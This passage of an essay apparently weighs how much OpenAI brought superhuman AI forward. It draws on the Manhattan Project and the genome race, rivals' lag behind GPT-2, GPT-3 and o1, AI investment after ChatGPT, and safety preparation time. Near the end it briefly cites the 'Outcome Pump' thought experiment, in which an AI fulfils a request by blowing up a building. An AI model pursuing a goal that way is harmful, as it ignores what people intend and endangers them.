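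The demonstration effect is the speed-up that rivals get from seeing that something works, apart from any details they are given. Soviet spies had been sending reports about the bomb since 1941, and Soviet physicists had learned a good deal from them about how to build one, but Stalin had approved only a small project. The destruction of Hiroshima persuaded him to pay for a bomb. Two weeks later he put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of a crash programme with priority over other uses of the country's resources. Nobody knows how long the Soviet Union, ruined by war, would otherwise have delayed the expense.

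Neither kind of help was enough by itself. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, which a stolen design could not supply. An AI lab that has read about a new method but can't get the chips to use it is in a similar position. Secrecy didn't work perfectly either. Leo Szilard and other physicists had arranged to keep nuclear research out of the journals so that it wouldn't help Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

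Without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union would have had no American design to steal and no Hiroshima to react to. Some country might then have built the first bomb in the early or mid-1950s. In that case, the project, which took three years, brought the bomb forward by at least five. But the Manhattan Project was most of the world's effort to build a bomb, and it began when physicists already understood the basic mechanism. A lab with 5% or 20% of its field, working on something nobody yet knows how to build, is in a very different position.

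If superhuman AI was decades away in 2015, a closer comparison for OpenAI is a physics laboratory before anyone knew about fission. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into pieces instead, but hardly anybody followed this up. If Fermi's group had tested her idea, physicists might have known about fission four years sooner. It is much less clear that the bomb would also have come four years sooner, since no government at peace in 1938 was likely to spend $2 billion on it.

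### The human genome

The race to read the human genome is a better test of how a new competitor affects an established leader, because the leader had already published its target dates. The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded by governments and charities, began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to finish by 2001.

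That autumn the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 its leaders brought the draft date forward to the spring of 2000. The two teams announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. In April 2003 the public project declared its sequence finished.

Just after Celera arrived, the public project cut two years from the seven it had left. Celera probably doesn't deserve all the credit. Faster sequencing machines were coming onto the market, and Venter's corporate partner also sold them to the public project, which might have beaten its old target without Celera. On the other hand, within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for much of the British work, announced a large increase in funding. This brought new money into the field, a small example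 of a growth effect. Celera also used the public project's data, so we can't infer from either team's date how fast it would have gone alone.

This is good evidence for Hoffman's worry that OpenAI would make DeepMind hurry. A credible rival changed the leader's plans within months, and the leader settled for a rough draft on the way to a finished sequence. But both teams knew how to read DNA and had a fixed amount to read, so more money and machines could predictably speed up the work. An AI lab decades from its goal has no such defined set of remaining tasks. The extra money would also have to continue after the race ended to move a distant date by much.

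### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples of people deliberately slowing technology down. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Caution or ethical objections have also held back nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Few countries have tried to clone or genetically alter people, though they have no explicit agreement against it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people think, and that people have a real choice about which technologies to build.

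One reply is that few of these technologies offered commercial rewards comparable to those of AI. A vaccine earns nothing until regulators approve it, and a country that cloned people would wait decades for any economic advantage. An AI lab can sell each model while it works on the next. Nuclear power supports Grace's argument better, because it was plainly very valuable and public opposition still slowed it in many countries. But other countries kept building reactors, so the technology kept developing.

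Grace also argues that an AI likely to destroy everyone, including its makers, has no commercial value. This is true, but it deters only people who believe the AI in question is that dangerous. A lab that expects to keep control of its model will still expect to profit from it, and will continue.

A temporary delay can be worthwhile, as Grace argues, though some people who dismiss slowing down seem to assume otherwise. The strep A trials stopped for about thirty years, which is as long as many people in 2015 expected to wait for superhuman AI.

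But regulators imposed that delay, and most of Grace's other examples also depended on governments or profession-wide norms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Other labs joined the pause, and within two years the field had replaced it with safety rules. An AI lab that stops while its competitors carry on has much less power over the date than a regulator that can stop them all.

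## How quickly rivals matched OpenAI

Part of the case that one lab barely changes the arrival date is that its rivals would soon have made the same discoveries. OpenAI's record is a partial test of this. The follow-on lag, the time between one lab reaching a capability and another matching it, ranged from about four months to two years for GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1, three of OpenAI's most important models. But these rivals had all seen OpenAI succeed, and the counterfactual shift depends on how long they would have taken if they hadn't.

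### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent English. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published a paper and a small version of the model, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, had already released a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research programme. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so the students collected a similar set of web pages by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. They took most of their code and settings from Grover, another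 group's language model. They wrote to OpenAI several times for details, without success. Their model's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was close to GPT-2's on most of the test sets.

Two beginners therefore needed about six months, though the work could be miserable. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, written by someone who attempted the same thing on Google's chips, calls the documentation a Kafkaesque nightmare.

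Hundreds of companies and universities could have afforded to train GPT-2 in 2018, but they lacked a reason to think that a larger text predictor was worth the trouble. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy, who puts the original training cost at about $43,000 and can now train an equally good model for about $73.

### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper on 28 May 2020, was much harder to match. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The most detailed account of what other labs did next is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities in 2022. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about thirty people, roughly seventeen of whom had helped develop large language models.

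Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network, one that uses all its parameters on every word, and if training it to predict text took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 required. His standard for a replication was stricter. The model had to have the same design as the original, be trained from scratch, and score within 2% of the original. Many of his figures are best guesses, some with ranges that span a factor of ten.

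| Model and lab | Finished training | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperClova, Naver (South Korea) | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Possibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs (Israel) | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| PaLM, Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B, Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | About 2% less accurate |

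DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months but didn't disclose it for another year. Anyone relying on published papers in the summer of 2021 would have thought DeepMind was still behind. Meta was the only lab that set out to copy GPT-3 exactly and succeeded. Its model came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper and only just met Cottier's 2% standard. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had the same aim but couldn't get enough chips, so its model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

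The delay made copying much cheaper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million and that the whole project, including experiments and false starts, used about $49 million of compute. He estimates $1.7 million and $6 million for Meta. Meta had newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and could use Nvidia's free software for training very large models. Its core team was also smaller, with about 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

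The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Cottier guesses, without much confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper. Measured between the dates training finished, DeepMind was 14 months behind and Google about 25. OpenAI delayed the paper partly because some people there worried about speeding up AGI. One staff member later played down the delay, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count."

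Smaller groups mainly lacked compute and, secondly, engineers who knew how to train a network across hundreds of chips. Google and DeepMind had plenty of both. Cottier concludes that they were delayed because they didn't realise how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. This fits what happened with GPT-2, and it makes the demonstration effect more important, because a lab that already has the chips and staff may need only to see that a method works.

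Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that did most to speed up similar projects. OpenAI released the technical information in May in a deliberately dull paper, without its usual blog post. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. Then, in July, people with early access began posting examples on Twitter of the model writing working code. Seeing what the model could do excited people, and searches peaked within a fortnight.

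But search traffic mostly reflects the general public, and research managers at Google could have read the paper in May. Cottier could not tell whether Google and DeepMind reacted to the paper, to the excitement in July or to gossip from inside OpenAI.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It published charts showing that the model did better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not explain the training method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, along with a paper on how to train one.

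*How far behind are open models?* estimates that open (or open-weight) models, whose trained parameters the public can download, lag closed models by about 4.3 months. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a chosen benchmark score and the first open model reaching it. R1 was the first open model to reach several scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. The method can go wrong when nobody has run a benchmark on all the important models, which is common.

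R1 did worse on WeirdML, a less familiar test made up of unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither R1 nor the improved version DeepSeek released in May 2025 caught up with o1 on it. Several other Chinese models roughly matched DeepSeek's but did no better. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched it on these tasks. Developers can prepare for well-known benchmarks, so the shorter lag on those may partly reflect that preparation.

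Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are harsher still, saying that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is hard to believe given how many people downloaded it, but they have a point that matching a score is different from matching a product. They consider more recent Chinese models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

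R1 was cheap by the usual accounting. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million in chip rental. It later put the cost of the additional reasoning training at about $294,000. Neither figure includes earlier research, failed experiments or salaries. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published soon after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the best American models in some respects, and at lower cost.

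### The gaps in 2026

The leading American labs are now so close together that it is hard to say who is following whom. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that scored over 155. Google did the same two weeks later and Meta on 8 April, so four companies passed 155 in about nine weeks. The uncertainty range on each score is about eleven points wide, so the order in which they passed it means little.

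Open models are a little further behind. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January, compared with three in Epoch AI's October 2025 measurement. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the score difference suggests a lag about twice as long.

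Individual Chinese models show the same spread. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, but GPT-5 had already scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a longer lag than Epoch's general average.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives similar figures from inside the industry, saying that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and that China is six to twelve months behind. He wants American labs to slow down without losing their lead, so he has a reason to want the lead to look comfortable. But Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had described Chinese labs in May as "not far behind" on model intelligence, and ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven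 months is at the low end of Amodei's range. All the benchmark figures compare released models, and a lab may have a better one that it hasn't released.

A shortage of compute could explain most of the Chinese lag. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. On Ho and colleagues' central figures, each halving of compute sets a lab back about two and a half months if its methods are equally good, so a lab with a ninth of the compute would be about eight months behind. This comparison is rough, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much its best lab can use for one model, but it suggests that Chinese labs' methods are about as good as American ones, whether they invented them or got them from others.

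### What rivals would have done without OpenAI

Chinese labs seem to have picked up many of American labs' techniques. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, out of the wind. Chinese labs can copy techniques that American labs have already shown to work, or buy cheaper versions of the same training exercises and datasets. They can also train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that American officials and AI companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this without permission.

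ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this China would be 13–14 months behind. If so, following the leader halves the lag. The follower gets data and methods as well as the knowledge that something is possible, so this is more than a demonstration effect. Still, it is a good reason to be wary of concluding that the world would have waited only six months without the leader because a rival caught up in six months.

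GPT-3 is a better test of what OpenAI's rivals would have done on their own, because some of their work was already under way. Geoffrey Irving, who led the safety side of DeepMind's language-model work, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019. He said GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push." So DeepMind was heading towards something like Gopher before it saw the GPT-3 paper. But Irving had come from OpenAI, so even this early start may have owed something to people who had learned about language models there.

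Google had the means as well. In January 2020 it published Meena, a chatbot that had taken about a third as much computation to train as GPT-3. A month after the GPT-3 paper, it published GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters that used only a fraction of them on each word. Google must have started work on GShard well before it saw GPT-3. But it seems to have had little interest in training one enormous general-purpose text predictor. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but she couldn't guess when and was unsure whether Google would have made it a priority. Even after seeing GPT-3, Google took about 18 months to train PaLM, which does not suggest that it was about to train such a model anyway.

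Cottier tried to work out how early GPT-3 was. He extended several trend lines for the growth of training compute, and on average they implied that a model of that size was due about 25 months later. But language models ten times above the trend were fairly common, and allowing for that reduced the figure to two months. A researcher who had trained large models thought that GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a year. Cottier gave these three answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

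0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

His 90% range is 5 to 17 months. The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the result a lot because the first two methods' estimates differ by nearly two years.

A model can arrive early without speeding up other labs. Cottier's estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind is lower, at six months, because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and interest in language models had been growing since 2018. His range is wide, from 1 to 18 months, because he knew almost nothing about either lab's plans at the time.

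Cottier also estimates that another lab would have taken six months to reach GPT-3's level if OpenAI had published nothing. Counted from May 2020, that is too short, because DeepMind took seven months even with the paper. A more sensible estimate adds the speed-up to those seven months. DeepMind would then have finished Gopher about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper, with a range of 8 to 25 months. Gopher was better than GPT-3, so a model that only equalled GPT-3 might have come slightly sooner.

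That calculation removes only the GPT-3 paper from history. Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-2 either, and Nvidia borrowed heavily from GPT-2's design for the model that people cited in 2020 as evidence that others were scaling up anyway. There would also have been no OpenAI paper in January 2020 showing how predictably language models improve as they get larger, and Irving might not have been at DeepMind urging his colleagues on.

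On the other hand, if OpenAI had not existed, its researchers would have worked somewhere else. Sutskever had come from Google, and he might have pushed for larger models there, with more chips. Google also invented the transformer, the network design that all of these language models use. Another company would have done some of what OpenAI did, though a large company with many other projects might have been slower to commit to it.

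Without OpenAI, the evidence allows a delay of about eight months to three years for a model like GPT-3. Eight months is plausible only if DeepMind would have gone ahead almost as fast without OpenAI's encouragement. Three years is close to the estimate from one of Cottier's trend lines, which is based on deep learning as a whole and put a training run of GPT-3's size in February 2023. Another, drawn through a few scattered points, put it in October 2026. A delay of one to two years seems most likely, which is roughly what people arguing in 2020 meant by a few years at most.

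o1 probably made less difference. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, as part of a project on solving mathematical problems. OpenAI's charts must have encouraged DeepSeek to put more effort into it. But a lab that already had the algorithm, and was about to have a strong enough model to use it on, might have got there by itself within a year or so.

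If GPT-3 had come two years later, superhuman AI might have been delayed by less than two years, because the compute overhang could have let the field make up some of the lost time. The field would have made up less if the investment that followed GPT-3 and ChatGPT had also come two years later.

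## Money, talent and rival labs

GPT-3 arriving a year or two early would matter much more for the date of superhuman AI if it also led investors and rivals to commit money sooner. OpenAI's strongest claim to have brought investment forward is its release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Companies have since spent far more on AI than ever before, but their spending had already been growing for a decade, so it should be compared with where that trend was heading.

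### Spending before and after ChatGPT

Corporate investment in AI rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $361 billion in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It then fell to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, before reaching $582 billion in 2025. Average growth was about 37% a year from 2013 to 2022 and about 32% a year from 2022 to 2025. These totals alone show no obvious break when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

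The totals are a crude measure, though. They include takeovers, which change who owns a company without paying for new research, and 2021 was a boom year for technology companies generally. Private investment, mostly venture capital, is a better measure. It fell from $113 billion in 2022 to $104 billion in 2023, then rose to $151 billion in 2024 and $345 billion in 2025. Growth therefore did speed up, but about two years after ChatGPT's release. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, received nearly half of the 2025 money.

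Spending on data centres followed a similar path. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres. Capex is spending on long-lived things such as buildings and computers. The last column below shows what the hyperscalers would have spent if capex had kept growing at its 2020 to 2022 average of about 28% a year.

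| Year | Hyperscaler capex | If 2020–22 growth had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $204 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $261 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $334 billion |
| 2026 (partly forecast) | $777 billion | $427 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | $547 billion |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | $700 billion |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | $897 billion |
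| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | $1.15 trillion |

For two years after ChatGPT's release, the hyperscalers spent less than the earlier trend implied. They spent about 25% more than the trend implied in 2025 and are on course to spend about 80% more than it implies in 2026. The trend is based on only two pandemic years, when Amazon was also building a lot of warehouses. If the underlying growth was slower than 28%, the later acceleration was larger than the table suggests.

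The growth rate of capex depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports growth of 70% a year since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, near the bottom of the dip. On Vanguard's figures, capex grew by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, but by only 38% a year from 2022 to 2025.

The change is clearer in the number of chips. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If it had also grown 2.5-fold in 2023, the quarterly additions would now be about 40% of their actual size and would take almost another year to reach it. The lag in capability would be shorter. On Ho and colleagues' central figures, a lab with 40% of the compute and equally good methods would be a little over three months behind.

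So 2023 looks like a burst. It left the field with more hardware, but the supply of new hardware did not keep growing as fast.

### How much of this ChatGPT caused

Investors reacted to ChatGPT almost at once. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do. A portfolio that bought shares in the companies with the most such work and shorted those with the least earned 5% in the two weeks after the release. Over so short a period, it is hard to attribute the gain to anything else. But the gain reflects what investors thought companies would earn by using AI, and it isn't evidence of whether anybody spent more on developing it.

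Executives also talked more about generative AI. Ning Jia and colleagues studied 6,163 transcripts of 2,015 companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. The share of calls that mentioned generative AI rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon after ChatGPT's release, according to *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, Mirova's summary of their paper.

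For a while, most companies did little about AI beyond talking about it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024) compared this talk with companies' accounts and found no similar rise in capital or research spending. By 2025 investment had risen too, but mainly at the largest companies. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that investment by companies that talk about AI often and favourably grew more slowly than other companies' in 2023, but about 25 percentage points faster in the first three quarters of 2025. The largest of these companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points that the group added to capital investment growth, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Smaller companies may still have contributed indirectly, since their demand for AI services gave those four a reason to build.

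Other evidence suggests that corporate interest in AI was rising well before ChatGPT. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, measured how closely managers' answers on earnings calls at 4,589 companies resembled recent, highly cited computer science papers. Managers' answers in nearly every industry shifted suddenly towards AI research between 2019 and 2022. Only those in education and computing infrastructure shifted again around ChatGPT's release. When a company's managers started talking more like AI researchers, its growth in capital spending rose by about 1% for roughly a year. Soto found a similar pattern in data that stop in 2015, so ChatGPT did not cause it.

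OpenAI might still have contributed to the earlier shifts, which happened in the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3. But probably not many makers of chemicals or machinery were reacting to GPT-2.

A more formal test also finds little evidence that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had a special effect. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compares annual data from before and after the release in four ways. In three, the trends were already diverging before the release, so later differences can't safely be attributed to ChatGPT. The fourth, which looks at employment growth, shows no such earlier divergence but finds no effect. This is weak evidence against an effect, because annual data can easily miss a sudden change and employment across whole industries is a poor proxy for spending at AI labs.

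The main rival explanation is that AI was already growing very fast. According to Human Progress, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. OpenAI did not exist for the first five years of this faster growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, about the same pace Epoch AI estimates for new computing capacity since 2024.

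OpenAI's emails support this explanation. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that it had recently become possible to run experiments 100 times larger than a single machine could handle, thanks to "the work of many different groups." A month later he mentioned that Google had used about 100 times the usual amount of compute to search for a better network design, and that Facebook had trained a large image model on 256 chips at once. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips at the time and estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. Google's other main AI group, DeepMind, had existed since 2010.

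The chip boom of 2023 also had its beginnings before ChatGPT. Nvidia had announced the H100, the chip that led the boom, in March 2022. A better chip was coming whatever OpenAI did, but Nvidia still needed customers. ChatGPT gave cloud companies a reason to order as many H100s as they could get, even while they were holding down their total spending. Most likely, ChatGPT brought many purchases forward in a field that was already growing quickly.

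### Google's response

Google is the clearest case of a rival changing course. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to 9to5Google's summary of that report, *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, chief executive Sundar Pichai disrupted the work of many groups and moved teams onto new AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023.

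Fortune (2023) noted that Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had. Google had also finished training PaLM, a much better model than GPT-3, a year before ChatGPT came out. Its researchers therefore already knew that large language models worked, but the executives who decided budgets and launches apparently weren't convinced until ChatGPT's release.

In a talk at Stanford, Google co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little in AI after publishing the transformer design in 2017 (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, and that "OpenAI ran with it."

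Google then merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs the combined lab, said the reason was that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Sergey Brin also came out of retirement and started working on Google's AI models.

Google's merger of its AI labs moved researchers and chips it already had onto one project, Gemini, without adding any. This helped Google compete with OpenAI but may have ended other promising work. For the whole field to grow faster, Google also had to spend more. It eventually did, and its parent company, Alphabet, reported capital expenditures of $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

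As in the genome race, a new competitor made the leader hurry, which is what Hoffman had predicted. But Brin told the story after a successful comeback, when it's easy to admit an earlier mistake. He didn't say how long Google would have waited without ChatGPT. Another chatbot, from Meta or a start-up, might have had the same effect a year or two later.

### Pay, researchers and new labs

OpenAI began to affect researchers' pay on the day its founders announced it. According to an email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 lists about $1.9 million in pay for Sutskever. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

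Higher pay enlarges the field slowly and after a delay, as students see the salaries and choose AI over physics or finance. If Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the total number of researchers doesn't change. OpenAI's direct contribution to that number was small for years. It had 55 employees in July 2017 and hoped to have 200 by January 2020.

Its influence on what researchers work on is easier to see. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted the papers on large language models at several conferences. At the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language and computers, the number rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Across all the conferences covered, there were about 1,300 such papers in 2025. Large language models had overtaken reinforcement learning as the most common topic in 2024.

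Part of the increase must be a change of vocabulary, since plenty of researchers were already studying these models in 2022 under other names, such as "pre-trained language models". Many of the others had switched from older problems such as machine translation, which changes the direction of the field more than its size. This could bring superhuman AI much closer if language models are the right path to it, but otherwise it has taken researchers away from work that would lead there.

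People who left OpenAI also founded competing labs. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after disagreements over safety and the company's direction. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in March 2023. Former OpenAI researchers led by Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first large funding round in 2025. Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round that September.

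OpenAI had 600 graphics chips in 2017. In late 2025, it and two of its descendants, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX), were among the five labs with the most compute, according to Epoch AI. This is probably the best evidence that counting only OpenAI's own share of the field understates its effect.

But some of the money and talent at Anthropic and xAI would have gone into AI anyway. Amodei, like Sutskever, came to OpenAI from Google, and might have pushed for larger models at Google if he had stayed. Amazon and Google have both put billions into Anthropic, and they could have spent that money on their own labs, though probably not all of it. Investors had reason to trust Anthropic's founders because several of them had built GPT-3.

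xAI is a stranger case. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and he was worried about Google long before OpenAI existed. If Altman had never emailed him in 2015, he might have founded a lab of his own years before 2023. Removing OpenAI from history removes xAI as we know it, but it doesn't remove a very rich man who wanted to compete with Google.

### Whether the money will last

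A few years of unusually fast growth would shift a distant arrival date by months, while a permanent increase could shift it by years. The forecasts that Vanguard collected suggest the smaller effect. In them, hyperscaler capex levels off at a little over $1 trillion from 2027, and by 2030 it is about what it would have been if growth had continued at its 2020–22 rate.

This coincidence depends heavily on the 28% growth rate, which the hyperscalers might never have kept up for a decade without the AI boom. Analysts are also cautious about predicting rapid growth several years ahead. Even if annual spending did return to the old trend, labs would keep whatever they had learned from several years of experiments on the extra chips.

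There are better reasons to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that this can't go on for long. Once the top labs use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

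The spending is also growing faster than the income that has to support it. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) reports that hyperscale companies' capex rose by 72% in the year to mid-2025, while their revenue had been growing by about 10% a year. According to S&P Global (2026), five companies' share of all capex by the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025. Analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028. S&P Global says that investment cycles like this one turn when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance.

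In autumn 2026 investors began to worry that this point was near. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Chip companies did worse, with an index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

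Spending may not fall as soon as share prices do, because companies order chips and start buildings long before they pay the full bill. The latest figures on chip shipments come from before the crash. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The previous slump is a useful guide. Corporate investment in AI fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, yet additions of AI computing capacity grew sixfold in 2023. Investors had become more cautious, but the largest technology companies had plenty of cash and could shift their budgets towards AI. S&P Global calculates that in 2021 S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital expenditure, three times the ratio at the height of the dot-com boom.

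Companies that fund their own AI work, such as Google, have less of a financial cushion now, partly because they have been spending on data centres. Labs that depend on outside money are at greater risk. OpenAI has signed a five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle that begins in 2027. It averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's whole compute commitment for 2026. If investors stay nervous, OpenAI will probably have to cut back before Google does.

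A long slump could undo much of the growth that ChatGPT set off. After the dot-com crash, the fibre-optic cables laid in the late 1990s remained useful for decades. AI chips age much faster, and most bought in 2026 will be badly out of date by the early 2030s. If superhuman AI is still decades away, the trained researchers and published methods will probably outlast the hardware.

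## Safety research and the time to prepare

The companies that rushed to match ChatGPT also gave safety researchers much better models to study. This matters to people who care more about whether anybody is ready for superhuman AI than about when it arrives. In a 2023 debate on an AI safety forum, one participant weighed OpenAI's effects against an extra three to seven years of alignment research. Another replied that those years might have been worth very little, because most alignment research done before language models would have been a dead end.

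Earlier writers tended to imagine an advanced AI as something like a computer program that would pursue its goal with no sense of what people really wanted. In one thought experiment, a machine called an Outcome Pump brings about whatever result its owner specifies, by any route. If asked to get the owner's mother out of a burning building, it might blow up the building. The participant thought that a pump guided by a language model would probably get this right, since language models learn a great deal about what people mean. A model can know what people want without acting on it, but at least the old difficulty of getting an AI to understand this looks smaller.

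### When preparation starts

Preparation time is the period between the first AI systems on which people can do useful safety work and the arrival of superhuman AI. A lab can bring superhuman AI closer and still lengthen this period if it brings the first useful systems forward by a larger amount. The dates below are invented, but the two-year shift in the first useful systems is at the upper end of the likely range for GPT-3.

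| | First useful models | Superhuman AI | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lab | 2022 | 2045 | 23 years |
| With the lab, if it mostly uses up spare compute | 2020 | 2044 | 24 years |
| With the lab, if the whole field also grows faster | 2020 | 2042 | 22 years |

Suppose the lab mostly uses up spare compute. Counting from 2015, the world loses two years before the first useful models and gains one year after them. This helps safety research overall if a year of safety work before the models is less than half as useful as a year of work after them. If early work is nearly as useful as later work, the world loses the equivalent of about a year of safety work.

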